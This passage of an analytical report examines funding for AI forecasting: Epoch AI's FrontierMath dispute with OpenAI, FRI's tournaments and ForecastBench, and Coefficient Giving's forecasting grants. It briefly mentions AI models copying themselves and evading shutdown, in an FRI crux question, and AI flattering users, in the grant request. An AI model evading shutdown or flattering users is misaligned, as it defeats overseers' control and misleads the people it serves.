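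Besiroglu replied to the post, saying that Epoch had made a mistake. Its contract prevented it from revealing OpenAI's role until around the launch of o3, and he thought it should have negotiated harder. Epoch later acknowledged, however, that the agreement had always allowed it to tell contributors that an AI company was the sponsor. Besiroglu also said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. A contributor doubted that even a written promise would help, because outsiders couldn't check whether OpenAI kept it and companies sometimes train on data without noticing.

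The dispute weakened the benchmark as evidence of AI progress. Epoch's lead mathematician believed that OpenAI's score was genuine but would not vouch for it before testing o3 on problems that OpenAI had not seen. Until then, a funder tracking AI progress in mathematics could not be sure whether the jump from 2% to 25% reflected better ability or OpenAI's access to the problems.

Some people who replied to the post had a different worry, that the benchmark would make AI more dangerous by speeding up its development. A developer who has the questions and answers can test hundreds of small experimental models and keep the changes that raise the score. If Epoch had kept the problems to itself and graded only finished models, the developer would have learned how good each model was but little about how to improve it. One participant asked whether this mattered, given how many hard problems companies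 already have. Another answered that good, very difficult tests are much scarcer than training data. A third thought that informing the world was worth some acceleration, and that the speed of progress once AI becomes very powerful matters more than when that happens. Nobody estimated how much time OpenAI had gained.

Epoch promised to tell contributors about sponsors in advance, to keep ownership of future benchmarks and to give AI companies equal access. The ownership promise came too late to cover FrontierMath's harder fourth tier, which OpenAI had also commissioned. Epoch kept 20 of that tier's 50 problems in a private set, a larger share than before. Epoch's page for the benchmark now states that OpenAI funded it and has exclusive access to part of it.

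Open Philanthropy responded by funding improvements to the FrontierMath benchmark. Its $70,000 grant in March 2025 paid for a tournament to measure how well human mathematicians do on a sample of the problems, and for checks that the benchmark captures everything the models can do, according to Longterm Wiki's *Epoch AI — FrontierMath Benchmark Improvements*.

### Mechanize

In April 2025 Besiroglu and three other employees left Epoch to start Mechanize, a company that creates simulated workplaces and training data so that AI can learn to do people's jobs. Much of the public reaction was hostile (Dyos, 2025, *A tech founder is getting skewered online*, Fortune). People worried about AI risk objected in particular that staff whose salaries had come largely from safety funders were now trying to speed up AI.

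Sevilla answered that Epoch is not a company incubator and that its staff hold many different views. Hobbhahn had left to found Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, and Epoch regarded both departures as natural. Epoch may negotiate a fair price with former staff who want to make money from work they did there.

In *You Better Mechanize*, TheZvi argued that the main question is when superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, will arrive. Mechanize's founders did not expect it before about 2045. If they are right, automating ordinary work now brings benefits long before the worst dangers, but if superintelligence is much closer, their work shortens the time left to prepare. The founders based their view partly on trends in the computing power AI developers used, which had grown ten-billion-fold in ten years and could perhaps grow another thousandfold before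 slowing. A safety funder could conclude from the same trend that patient research is worth funding, whereas Mechanize's founders took it as a reason to go faster.

The formula for decision value leaves out this kind of harm, because Epoch's readers include developers and investors whose plans may conflict with the funder's. Suppose a year of Epoch's work costs $5 million and makes $200 million of safety spending 5% more effective, a gain of $10 million. If the work also brings advanced AI forward by one day, and the funder would pay $3 million to avoid each day of acceleration, the funder still comes out $2 million ahead. With two days of acceleration, the funder loses $1 million. These figures are invented, and nobody has measured the real acceleration. Epoch is much smaller than companies with revenues in the tens of billions of dollars, which suggests a small effect, but a widely used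 benchmark could have more influence than its budget implies.

Epoch AI acknowledges that many of its projects may advance the state of the art. It says that it chooses them to improve public understanding and takes no position on whether faster progress is good. Abigail Olvera of the Golden Gate Institute for AI, a policy group, told Epoch that all camps in Washington trust it because they don't suspect it of motivated reasoning. If a funder insisted that Epoch work only for safety, Epoch would probably lose some of that trust, and its data would have less influence on people who don't already agree with the funder.

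### Epoch's income up to 2026

Open Philanthropy, Epoch's largest funder, kept funding it after Mechanize launched. Its $8.5 million grant is dated to the month of the launch, so it may have approved the money before it knew about Mechanize. That can't be true of the 2026 grants, which total $26.1 million, more than Epoch had received from the same funder in its first four years. Two of them are for specific purposes, $2.74 million for the data centre tracker and $600,000 for computing. In January 2026 Epoch had asked donors for $3 million and said it could use a further $10 million. The October grant alone is well above the combined $13 million and more than four times what Epoch spent in 2025, though it may have to last several years.

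Jaan Tallinn gave $600,000 in January 2025, soon after OpenAI's role became public. The Survival and Flourishing Fund added $195,000 and $451,000 in 2026. Other donations with published amounts total less than $1 million. Coefficient Giving has supplied about 96% of the total. Two of the four people on Epoch's board in January 2026, Cotra and Davidson, wrote Open Philanthropy's main timelines reports. These ties probably help Epoch choose questions that matter to its funder, but Coefficient Giving also takes figures for its own timelines from a group that depends on its money.

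Epoch AI's other source of income is paid work. Its clients since 2024 include OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, whose models it ranks. Epoch developed the method behind its capabilities index with researchers and funding from Google DeepMind. In 2026 OpenAI paid for an audit of FrontierMath's data and for software to check answers to a new set of unsolved problems. Epoch says it insists on editorial independence and charges at least as much as industry consultants do, so that donors don't subsidise its clients.

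Epoch also invests some of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks. It reasons that the shares will gain most if AI advances quickly, which is when its work matters most. The investment gives Epoch a financial interest in the pace of AI progress, which it measures.

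## The Forecasting Research Institute: tournaments, expert panels and commissioned forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asks people to forecast the effects of AI and studies which people forecast well, whereas Epoch measures what AI systems can do. Open Philanthropy has granted FRI about $17.8 million, roughly one and a half times what it has granted Metaculus.

| Amount | Purpose | Programme |
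|---|---|---|
| $6,305,675 over three years | Science of forecasting | Forecasting |
| $150,000 | Project for forecasters who disagree about AI risk | Forecasting |
| $75,000 | Prize for a tournament on existential risk | Forecasting |
| $60,000 | Analysis of accuracy in past forecasting competitions | Forecasting |
| $100,000 | Benchmark of AI forecasting | AI risk |
| $1,071,000 over two years | Panel of AI experts | AI risk |
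| $10,080,000 over three years | Science of forecasting and its use in policy | Forecasting |

Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute — Science of Forecasting* reproduces the text for Open Philanthropy's $6.3 million grant, made in December 2022 after earlier support for planning by Tetlock. The grant aimed to advance forecasting "as a tool to improve public policy and reduce existential risk", partly by building a new platform and testing different techniques. When Open Philanthropy renewed its support in February 2025, it added the aim "to increase the relevance of forecasting for high-stakes policy decisions", presumably because staff thought the forecasts were not yet relevant enough. Neither text names a decision or anyone who would make one.

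About 93% of the money came from the forecasting programme, so FRI, unlike Epoch, competed for it mainly with other forecasting projects.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, FRI had 80 superforecasters and 89 experts estimate the chances of catastrophes such as nuclear war, pandemics and AI takeover. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a four-stage process. FRI rewarded participants for accuracy and for written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

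The median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100, from any cause, at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. For extinction caused by AI, the medians were 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. The third of participants who worried most about AI had a median of 7.5%, which was 750 times the 0.01% median of the third who worried least.

Participants exchanged millions of words over several months, but their forecasts barely converged. FRI's researchers suspected that participants had looked for evidence to support what they already believed, since nobody would check the long-range forecasts for decades. Participants who worried most about AI gave extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was.

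Estimates of very small risks also depend on the format in which people give them. In a survey that FRI published in 2023, the median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered with a percentage. When they answered in the form "1 in X" and saw examples such as the chance of a lightning strike, the median was 1 in 15 million. A funder who ranks risks by such estimates could rank them differently if the survey used another format.

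By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probabilities that each group had given to what AI actually achieved:

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
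| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. If the four results had been independent, their combined probability would have been about 65 times higher under the experts' forecasts than under the superforecasters'. But all four reflected the same rapid improvement in language models, so together they are probably little stronger as evidence than a single result, to which the experts gave two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did.

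Over all 38 questions, which also covered climate technology and weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate. On climate technology, they instead overestimated progress, expecting cheaper green hydrogen and much more carbon capture than there was by 2024. Neither group's individual forecasters beat a simple rule that assumed no change or one that extended the current trend. These rules had an advantage because many questions concerned slow trends or rare events that didn't happen. Taking the median of many forecasts greatly improved accuracy, but the median still did not clearly beat the trend rule.

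FRI had also hoped to use short-range accuracy to judge whose views of long-term risk to trust, but it found no correlation between how accurate people had been about the next three years and how worried they were about extinction. A funder in 2025 deciding whether to plan for a 3% or a 0.38% risk from AI therefore learned that the superforecasters had been too cautious about AI progress, but very little about which risk estimate was better. The next large group of questions resolves in 2030.

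### The search for cruxes

The $150,000 project examined the disagreement about AI. In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 11 people who were sceptical of AI risk, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 who were concerned about it. The concerned participants were all experts recommended by Open Philanthropy staff and people in the effective altruism community, so Open Philanthropy was partly funding a test of its own circle's views.

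Over eight weeks the participants read, debated and held video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants said the arguments hadn't caused the changes in their estimates. Misunderstanding probably doesn't explain the remaining disagreement, because each group could summarise the other's case well. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025) is the peer-reviewed version of the study.

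FRI also asked both groups for cruxes that would resolve by 2030. One of the best was whether METR, or a similar group, would conclude that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown outside the laboratory. The concerned group's median probability was 28.3% and the sceptics' was 1%. Even so, FRI expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between a typical pair, or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points.

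An example with partly invented numbers shows why the effect is so small. A concerned person starts at 20% and would move to 24% if METR found these abilities, or to 18.4% if it had found none by 2030. A sceptic starts at 0.12% and would move to 4% or 0.08%. If METR finds the abilities, both people become more worried and the gap stays at about 20 points. If it finds none, the gap narrows by about 1.5 points, nearly all of it because the concerned person becomes less worried. The expected narrowing is between 1.1 and 1.5 points, depending on which group's probability of the finding is used.

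The same finding would multiply the sceptic's estimate by more than 30. A sceptical funder who would start an AI safety programme at a 1% risk would then start one. A question can therefore change what one person does even if it barely brings two people's estimates closer. FRI's own "value of information" measure for questions counts how far a forecast is likely to move, but leaves out decisions and their payoffs.

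The groups agreed on many of the questions that timelines research studies. Both thought it very likely that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 (90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned group). Near-term economic effects and progress on many AI capabilities were weak cruxes. But the groups disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force that determines the future, with median dates of 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the sceptics. The sceptics put the chance of some very bad outcome from AI in the next thousand years, including large falls in population or wellbeing, at 30%, and the concerned group put it at 40%.

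This weakens the cross-cutting argument for forecasting grants. Agreeing on when AI will match people at most work leaves these two groups about as far apart as before on how much to spend on preventing extinction. A better estimate of how long AI will then take to far exceed human ability would help more, since the groups did disagree about that.

One reader of the result concluded that an argument is probably poor if it fails to persuade smart people with good forecasting records, especially when its supporters have a personal stake in being right. Another replied that anyone predicting a break with history has to rely on theory, because the historical record favours the other side by default. The concerned group did give more weight to arguments with many steps, while the sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly. For both groups, one of the most informative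 cruxes was whether their peers would change their minds.

### ForecastBench and the comparison with superforecasters

The $100,000 grant paid for work with the laboratory of Jacob Steinhardt, one of the three researchers who had informed Karnofsky's estimate in 2016. *ForecastBench* (2024) uses only questions that have no answer yet when the models submit their forecasts, because a language model may already have read the answer to a question about the past. A program writes some of the questions from templates, using data series such as share prices or conflict records. Others come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, including Metaculus. A group of superforecasters answered a set of questions in 2024, and their results remain the human standard. The best models did clearly worse.

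The gap between models and superforecasters then narrowed steadily. *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, from the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), put it at 0.017 Brier points, about as much as models had gained in the previous year. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, scored 0.117, and a preview of Grok 4.20 scored 0.102 a year later, which would put the superforecasters at about 0.085. A forecaster who always gave the eventual outcome a probability of about 68% would score 0.102, and one who gave it about 71% would score 0.085. FRI extrapolated that AI would catch up in November 2026, with a range from January 2026 to November 2027.

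In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind had probably matched superforecasters. Cassi's system was also the first model to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions, which depend more on judgment about unusual events. The evidence for parity is that the tests did not find a difference between the systems and the superforecasters. For Cassi's system the p-value was 0.41, meaning that if the two were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large 41% of the time. For the other systems it was about 0.15. These results don't rule out a small real gap.

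Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services and so has a financial interest in the result, disputed the comparison. Its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) points out that the superforecasters answered their questions once, in 2024, and that the new models answer different ones. FRI adjusts the scores for question difficulty, but each adjustment adds uncertainty. Organisations also submit many systems, so one may beat the superforecasters by luck. FRI accepts that the comparison becomes less reliable over time and planned to survey superforecasters again in autumn 2026.

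Another objection is that the models may be copying market prices instead of making their own forecasts. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* cites FRI's own finding that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it had seen, so the model was mostly copying. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a recalculation by a pseudonymous writer, examined 527 entrants. Among those with enough resolved market questions, 442 did worse than the price they had received, and none beat it by more than luck could explain across so many tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came close.

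For a funder, AI forecasters' copying of market prices matters more than the ranking. A good AI forecaster would be most useful on the funder's own questions, such as whether a particular safeguard would reduce accidents, and those usually have no market price to copy. ForecastBench doesn't yet test either machines or people well on such questions. Rosenberg, FRI's chief executive, expects AI to make good forecasts more than 100 times cheaper and faster, which would make forecasts on these questions affordable. The benchmark would then be worth far more than its $100,000 if funders could use it to decide which of these forecasts to trust.

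### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

In June 2025 FRI began surveying a standing panel of over 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public, and it plans to continue every month until 2028. The experts are computer scientists, economists, industry staff and people who work on AI policy.

The early record shows the same bias as the tournament. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best AI system to score 14% on a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI*. FRI concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. One reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so the forecast for 2026 amounted to two correct answers and GPT-5.2 solved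 five. Earlier models had already solved three between them. The experts still underestimated progress, as in the tournament, but by less than the percentages suggest.

On April 20, 2026, FRI asked how long a software task AI would complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, with length measured by the time a human expert needs. The record was then 1.5 hours. Experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours and superforecasters' was 3.5. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, already close to both year-end forecasts.

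The panel also forecast when AGI will arrive. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses a strict definition: in every mainly non-physical occupation, a commercial system must outperform a roughly 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If they do agree, the experts' median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. The superforecasters' median date was 2047.

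Together these answers imply roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, which is twice the probability Karnofsky's test requires and seven years before his 20-year limit. A funder deciding only whether to prioritize AI can therefore use this panel despite its bias. If "short" means AGI by 2039, a funder choosing between the two hypothetical portfolios would choose the long one, because 20% is below the 42% threshold for choosing the short one. But the panel has repeatedly underestimated the speed of AI progress, and nobody knows how much to adjust its AGI forecast based on its errors about test scores.

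Members of FRI's panel have raised their forecasts of AI's importance, the superforecasters by more than the experts. In 2025 and again in 2026, FRI asked them how important AI would be by 2040 on the forecaster Nate Silver's 1-to-10 scale for ranking technologies, on which electricity is an 8. Among the 264 who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

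Forecasts about AI are often too low, but not always. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the combined forecasts in its survey for 2025 were about right on benchmarks, too low on revenue growth, and too high on how much the public would care about AI. AI Futures Project is known for short timelines, so the people who answer its survey probably differ from FRI's panel. Rosenberg wants to use the panel's growing record to find which members have been most accurate about AI and publish their views on other questions. If he succeeds, funders would have a better basis for choosing between forecasts than the median of everyone asked.

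### The misreported scenario question

FRI asked its expert panel what percentage of panellists would choose each scenario for AI progress, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened. The average answer was 23% for the "rapid" scenario, in which AI writes prize-worthy novels and does years of research in days, and 28% for the "slow" scenario. In November 2025 FRI reported these figures as the chances the average expert gave each scenario, which the panel had not estimated.

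The share of panellists expected to describe progress as rapid can be very different from the probability that it will be rapid. A panellist who is certain that progress will be moderate, but expects 23% of colleagues to describe it as rapid, should answer 23% to FRI's question. The share equals the probability only if the panel will be unanimous in 2030, whichever scenario happens. FRI uses such questions because it can reward accurate answers even where no outside fact will settle the matter.

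A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum raised the problem, and titotal, a pseudonymous blogger, wrote the explanation that persuaded FRI. By early December FRI had corrected its report and forum post, which now say that the average expert thinks 23% of the panel will choose the rapid scenario. The critic also objected that even the slow scenario was ambitious, since it included AI that could do about half of all eight-hour freelance software jobs. An FRI researcher answered that panellists only had to choose the best match, and that some thought AI had already reached the slow scenario.

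The correction makes the number less useful to a funder, who could have put a 23% chance of very rapid progress by 2030 straight into the formula for decision value. To use a prediction that 23% of a panel will describe events that way, the funder would also need to know how each panellist expects the others to vote. The panel's AGI question is also about what most panellists will say, but FRI reported those forecasts in the same terms as the question.

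### The benchmark request for proposals

Rosenberg has named one public case in which FRI's work changed grants. He says the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament partly inspired Open Philanthropy to request proposals for better AI benchmarks. Open Philanthropy told FRI this, and Rosenberg notes that the request cites the tournament.

Open Philanthropy cited the institute's work in late 2023 when it invited proposals for tests of whether AI agents could do difficult real-world work. It argued that existing benchmarks could not settle how powerful AI would soon be, and one footnote gives the tournament as an example. The most and least worried thirds of participants differed 750-fold in their estimates of extinction risk, but both expected AI to score about 87% on MATH and 89% on MMLU by 2030, so such scores could not show which group was right. Another footnote cites the adversarial collaboration,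 where a question about whether AI could copy itself and evade shutdown divided the two sides. Open Philanthropy took this as early evidence that harder and more realistic tests could change people's minds.

The research would therefore have been just as useful if every extinction estimate in the tournament had been wrong. It found that people who disagree about catastrophe agree about test scores, which gave a funder reason not to expect much from more tests of the same kind.

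It is less clear how much of the decision came from FRI. The request also refers to GPT-4's surprising ability, several researchers' criticisms of existing benchmarks and public disagreement among experts, any of which could have led to something similar. Ajeya Cotra, who drafted most of the request, was already trying to clarify timelines and risks. She also thanked Ezra Karger, FRI's research director, for comments on a draft, so the citation isn't independent evidence of FRI's reach. The claim that the tournament "partially inspired" the request seems fair.

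Open Philanthropy closed the request in July 2024 after making $25 million in grants. Most of the money went to researchers who build tests, including $547,452 to Carnegie Mellon University for tests of web-based office work and more than $1 million to Princeton University for tests of software engineering. Forecasting organisations received little of it. The request explicitly excluded projects like the tournament that had helped to inspire it. FRI received $100,000 for ForecastBench, or 0.4% of the total. The $532,400 that Metaculus received for its contests between people and language models apparently came from the same request, which would bring the forecasting organisations' share to about 2.5%.

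Forecasting did better in a companion request, which covered studies of AI's real-world effects. Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* listed the tournament as an example of the work it would fund and emphasized conditional forecasts, which estimate an outcome on the assumption that something else happens. The request closed in May 2024 after Open Philanthropy had made $2 million in grants, including one for a panel of experts on the capabilities and economic effects of AI. That description matches the $1,071,000 Open Philanthropy gave FRI, which would then have received more than half the money. Karger had contributed to discussions about that request too, as can happen in a small field, where the people who can advise on a call for proposals are often the people who will apply.

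If this were FRI's only effect, its research would have had to make the $25 million do about 71% more good to justify all the money FRI received, and nobody claims it did. But the tournament was a small part of FRI's work, and a 5% improvement would already be worth $1.25 million. The grants may also have done harm. A forum user noted that at least two recipients were professors who build AI agents and might use the tests to make them more capable. Open Philanthropy had considered this risk and decided the benefits outweighed it. In early 2025, Open Philanthropy's *Improving capability evaluations for AI governance* announced a further call, with grants of $200,000 to $5 million, so the funder evidently still thought better tests were worth funding.

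### Confidential advice

Most of the influence Rosenberg claims for FRI is private, and FRI can't share most of the details. He says FRI has completed research that Coefficient Giving commissioned to inform its grants. He also says FRI's forecasts have affected decisions about AI companies' capability scaling policies, which set out the safeguards a company will add as its models become more dangerous. FRI has advised senior US national security officials and given presentations to bodies such as the Congressional Budget Office, and he reports that ForecastBench attracted interest in Washington.

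Outsiders can check the benchmark request and the citations of FRI in major reports and newspapers, including the International AI Safety Report, The Economist and the New York Times. They can't check whether a company changed any safeguard after reading a forecast. Companies and security agencies have good reasons to keep such advice private. Those reasons are weaker for Coefficient Giving, which already publishes the amounts and purposes of its grants. It could name a grant that the commissioned research changed, or say that the research confirmed its plans.

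One commenter replied that the work on company policies was not a success, because the policies were poor or companies ignored them for the sake of profit, and companies would probably have behaved the same way without FRI. The commenter added that FRI might have made the policies worse, since superforecasters tend to think extinction from AI is very unlikely, and called their 1% estimate in the tournament ludicrous. That figure was their median for extinction from every cause. Their estimate for AI was even lower, which makes the complaint stronger. The two criticisms don't fit together well, though, because bad advice about policies does little harm if companies ignore them.

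Rosenberg answered that FRI's work for companies has mostly concerned the use of AI to make biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks, and which safeguards would help. On those subjects, superforecasters and specialists have largely agreed. This reasonably answers the charge that FRI brought the tournament's low extinction estimates into company policy. It is weaker evidence that the advice was good, because two groups can agree and both be wrong.

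In a July 2025 biosecurity study, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) reported that 46 biosecurity experts and 22 top forecasters thought recent AI capabilities could make a human-caused epidemic two to five times as likely. Most of the experts had expected AI to reach one critical threshold no earlier than 2030, but it did so in early 2025. A company that timed its safeguards by that forecast would have been about five years late. It could have avoided depending on the date by asking the same panel how much each safeguard would reduce the risk, then adding the safeguards when its own tests showed the capability. Rosenberg thinks forecasts about the effects of safeguards are often the most helpful kind for decision-makers. If most of FRI's private advice is of that kind, its record of underestimating AI progress matters less to its clients than to a funder who reads its forecasts of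 when AGI will arrive.

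## Coefficient Giving's Forecasting Fund: its selection criteria and its closure

Most of FRI's money came from a programme that treated forecasting as a cause in its own right. Open Philanthropy had made forecasting grants since 2015, and Muehlhauser's AI governance team used to choose them. In January 2024, Open Philanthropy gave the job to two full-time staff, Benjamin Tereick and Javier Prieto, the reviewer of the Metaculus tournament. In *New Grantmaking Program*, Tereick (2024) wrote that he wanted to support projects that would get decision-makers to use forecasting more, and projects that would produce accurate forecasts on questions that could plausibly influence their decisions. He was not yet sure which type of project was most promising, so he expected to try several.

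### The sceptical reception

Many readers on the Effective Altruism Forum doubted that forecasting deserved a programme. Lifland, in the comment that criticised the platform grants, judged most of Open Philanthropy's forecasting grants much less valuable than its AI safety grants. He excluded grants like Epoch's, which he counted as AI work. His view depended partly on his AI timelines. He saw about a 15% chance that AI far more capable than people would arrive by 2027, which made projects unrelated to AI look less urgent.

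Lifland also thought the effective altruism community overrated superforecasters. Deciding whether to fund an organisation is in effect forecasting how the grant will turn out, and he expected superforecasters to do this much worse than grantmakers, who know the field. He guessed that 30% to 60% of full-time AI safety staff would qualify as superforecasters if they put in the time.

Ozzie Gooen, who works on forecasting tools, replied that it was unfair to compare forecasting, a young field, with AI safety, which has had more time to attract good people and ideas. He compared forecasting to accounting, which rarely leads to one large, clear decision but improves an organisation's direction. Lifland answered that Tetlock had been working on forecasting for a long time, while few people had worked on AI safety before the mid-to-late 2010s. He later said that he had probably overstated some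 points and was not confidently claiming that the programme shouldn't exist. Lifland was affiliated with Sage, a maker of forecasting tools that received a grant from the programme three months later.

Another commenter argued that if forecasts were useful, companies would pay consultancy rates for them, and few do. Someone replied that an executive who buys forecasts gets a small share of any gain and all of the embarrassment if they prove him wrong. But business owners would get the whole gain, and they aren't buying many forecasts either.

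Tereick (2024) conceded that judgmental forecasting had been less successful than people might have expected ten years earlier. He promised to ask applicants why their work was not already a large industry, far more often than grantmakers in other areas would. He thought the reason might be free-riding, because working out the best methods is expensive and everyone can use the results, so no single company pays. This is a good reason for a foundation to fund research on methods, but it does less to explain why companies don't buy existing forecasts.

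Tereick also pointed out that forecasting had received only about 1% of Open Philanthropy's spending. This small share limits what the funder could lose, but the money might still have done more good elsewhere. He expected that if forecasting looked like a success in five to ten years, hard thinking about its value for decisions would have been crucial.

### Spending

By November 2025 the programme had made 31 grants totalling over $44 million, according to Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting*. This apparently includes grants from before 2024. FRI's two largest grants came to $16.4 million, and Metaculus had received $11.25 million for its platform. The other large recipient was ARLIS, a University of Maryland laboratory that researches intelligence and security, which received $8.0 million.

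Good Ventures' *Showing grants tagged "Forecasting"* gives award dates for most of the large grants. The table also includes two Metaculus grants, from 2022 and 2023, that the list omits.

| Year | Awards | Largest award |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $8.3 million | ARLIS, $8.0 million |
| 2022 | $11.8 million | FRI, $6.3 million |
| 2023 | $3.1 million | Metaculus, $3.0 million |
| 2024 | $3.3 million | Metaculus, $2.75 million |
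| 2025, to November | $10.1 million | FRI, $10.1 million |

In its first year, the new team awarded less than a third of the 2022 amount. The yearly totals vary so much because Good Ventures counts each grant in full in the year it is awarded, even if the recipient spends it over three years.

People who follow the fund have put its 2025 grants at $15.9 million, which is plausible, but published awards confirm only about two thirds of that. The published list has $10.1 million for 2025, and a newsletter from Open Philanthropy (2025) mentions another grant, of $356,000, to the company FutureSearch. Two undated grants, to Mantic and the Swift Centre, would raise the total to $11.3 million if they also date from 2025. The remaining $4.6 million could be awards made in the last weeks of the year or awards missing from the list.

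The smaller grants give a better idea of what the team was looking for:

| Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Mantic | $610,000 | Better forecasts from language models, with uses in AI governance |
| Sage | $550,000 | Software tools for forecasters, such as Fatebook |
| FutureSearch | $356,000 | Automatic writing of forecasting questions |
| Swift Centre | $200,000 | Forecasting workshops for UK policymakers and a public report |
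| International Institute for Strategic Studies | $33,000 | A forecasting session |

Open Philanthropy funded FutureSearch because it saw question writing as a key bottleneck to wider use of forecasting tools. The Swift Centre's workshops served that aim most directly but received less than 0.5% of the programme's total funding. Much more went to platforms and research on methods.

### The request for proposals

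In its newsletter of December 19, 2025, Coefficient Giving announced a request for proposals on AI for forecasting and sound reasoning. The team planned to award $8 million to $10 million, roughly three times its total for 2024. It expected most grants to be between $100,000 and $1 million, for projects lasting six months to two years.

The team wanted its AI for forecasting grants to support systems that make forecasts or do part of the work, such as building a model or explaining the reasoning behind a probability. It wanted its sound reasoning grants to support tests and tools that make AI more truthful, more consistent and better at recognising its own limits. Companies already have a commercial reason to stop their models inventing court cases, but subtler errors don't drive customers away, and mild flattery may even please users. The team hoped to pay for improvements that companies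 would not make on their own, though it was less sure of its plans for sound reasoning and expected to fund fewer projects in that area.

Coefficient Giving judged proposals by how likely they were to succeed and how much their success would affect high-stakes decisions, meaning those with a sizable effect on many people. The team had in mind decisions by lawmakers, senior officials, and scientists and executives at AI and biotechnology companies.

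The two criteria combine into an expected value. Suppose one applicant has an 80% chance of making a tool slightly more accurate, which would be worth $300,000 to its users. Another has a 20% chance of getting a regulator to use forecasts in decisions, which would be worth $3 million. The first proposal has an expected value of $240,000 and the second $600,000, although the second will probably fail. These figures are hypothetical, and Coefficient Giving published no such figures or weights.

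Applicants could cite a realistic budget, relevant experience or the success of similar projects to show that their project would probably succeed. To show that it would matter, they could explain how it improved on current practice, describe work with high-stakes decision-makers, give evidence that such people wanted the project, or connect it to global catastrophic risks. The team told applicants that evidence of demand and a connection to catastrophic risk were not required.

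The sceptics of 2024 had mainly asked for evidence of demand. There is a reasonable case for not requiring it, since decision-makers may not know they want a tool nobody has built. But without that requirement, the team could fund an excellent tool that no decision-maker would use.

### The test of relevance

The team wanted forecasts to be more accurate or more relevant. It measured accuracy with proper scoring rules, like the one Metaculus uses. It considered a forecast relevant if it concerned something consequential and guided action. Coefficient Giving gave the example of a candidate whose chance of winning an election rises from 45% to 60%. The election may matter to millions of people, but the change has no clear implications for what most of them should do.

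Suppose the candidate has promised a tariff that would cost an importer $1 million to prepare for. An importer who would save $5 million by preparing if the candidate wins should prepare whenever the chance of a win is above 20%, while one who would save $1.2 million should prepare only if it is above 83%. The new forecast doesn't change either decision. It matters only to importers who would save between about $1.7 million and $2.2 million. For example, an importer who would save $2 million gains $200,000 in expectation by preparing when the chance is 60%.

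A commenter on the 2024 announcement had made a similar complaint about a forecast giving a 26% chance that Vladimir Putin would lose power within two years. The commenter argued that a government needs to know what his departure would mean for Russia and Ukraine, which it can't learn from the probability alone.

Coefficient Giving thought that conditional forecasts, such as a forecast of emissions under a given carbon tax, would often be more relevant. A government could compare forecasts with and without the tax to estimate what it would gain by acting. But countries that adopt a carbon tax tend to be cutting emissions already, so part of the predicted difference may come from the kind of government rather than the tax. Also, nobody can score the forecast for the policy that the government rejects. A funder can therefore check the accuracy of an election forecast much more easily than that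 of a conditional forecast.

The team also offered to fund AI tools that would break a vague question, such as the overall effect of a policy, into quantities that people can forecast. It was also interested in benchmarks that measure relevance, which ForecastBench does not do. Applicants proposing new accuracy benchmarks had to make a strong case that these would improve on existing ones.

These projects probably deserved the money more than projects to make AI forecasters more accurate. The team expected AI models to match superforecasters, perhaps before 2030, even without special training. The best systems had probably done so on ForecastBench by July 2026 and were close on Metaculus. If general-purpose models are improving this fast without help, a grant for accuracy gains a lead of a year or two. Better scores on public questions also won't make a forecaster address the decision a particular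 official faces.

### The worry about speeding up AI

Work on AI forecasters could also make AI more generally capable, by producing training data or giving developers new benchmarks to compete on. Coefficient Giving judged that the benefits probably outweighed this risk. It argued that the sums were modest, that the projects would apply existing models without improving the underlying technology, and that the tools would make models more transparent and truthful. It also worded the request to avoid rewarding agentic or deceptive abilities.

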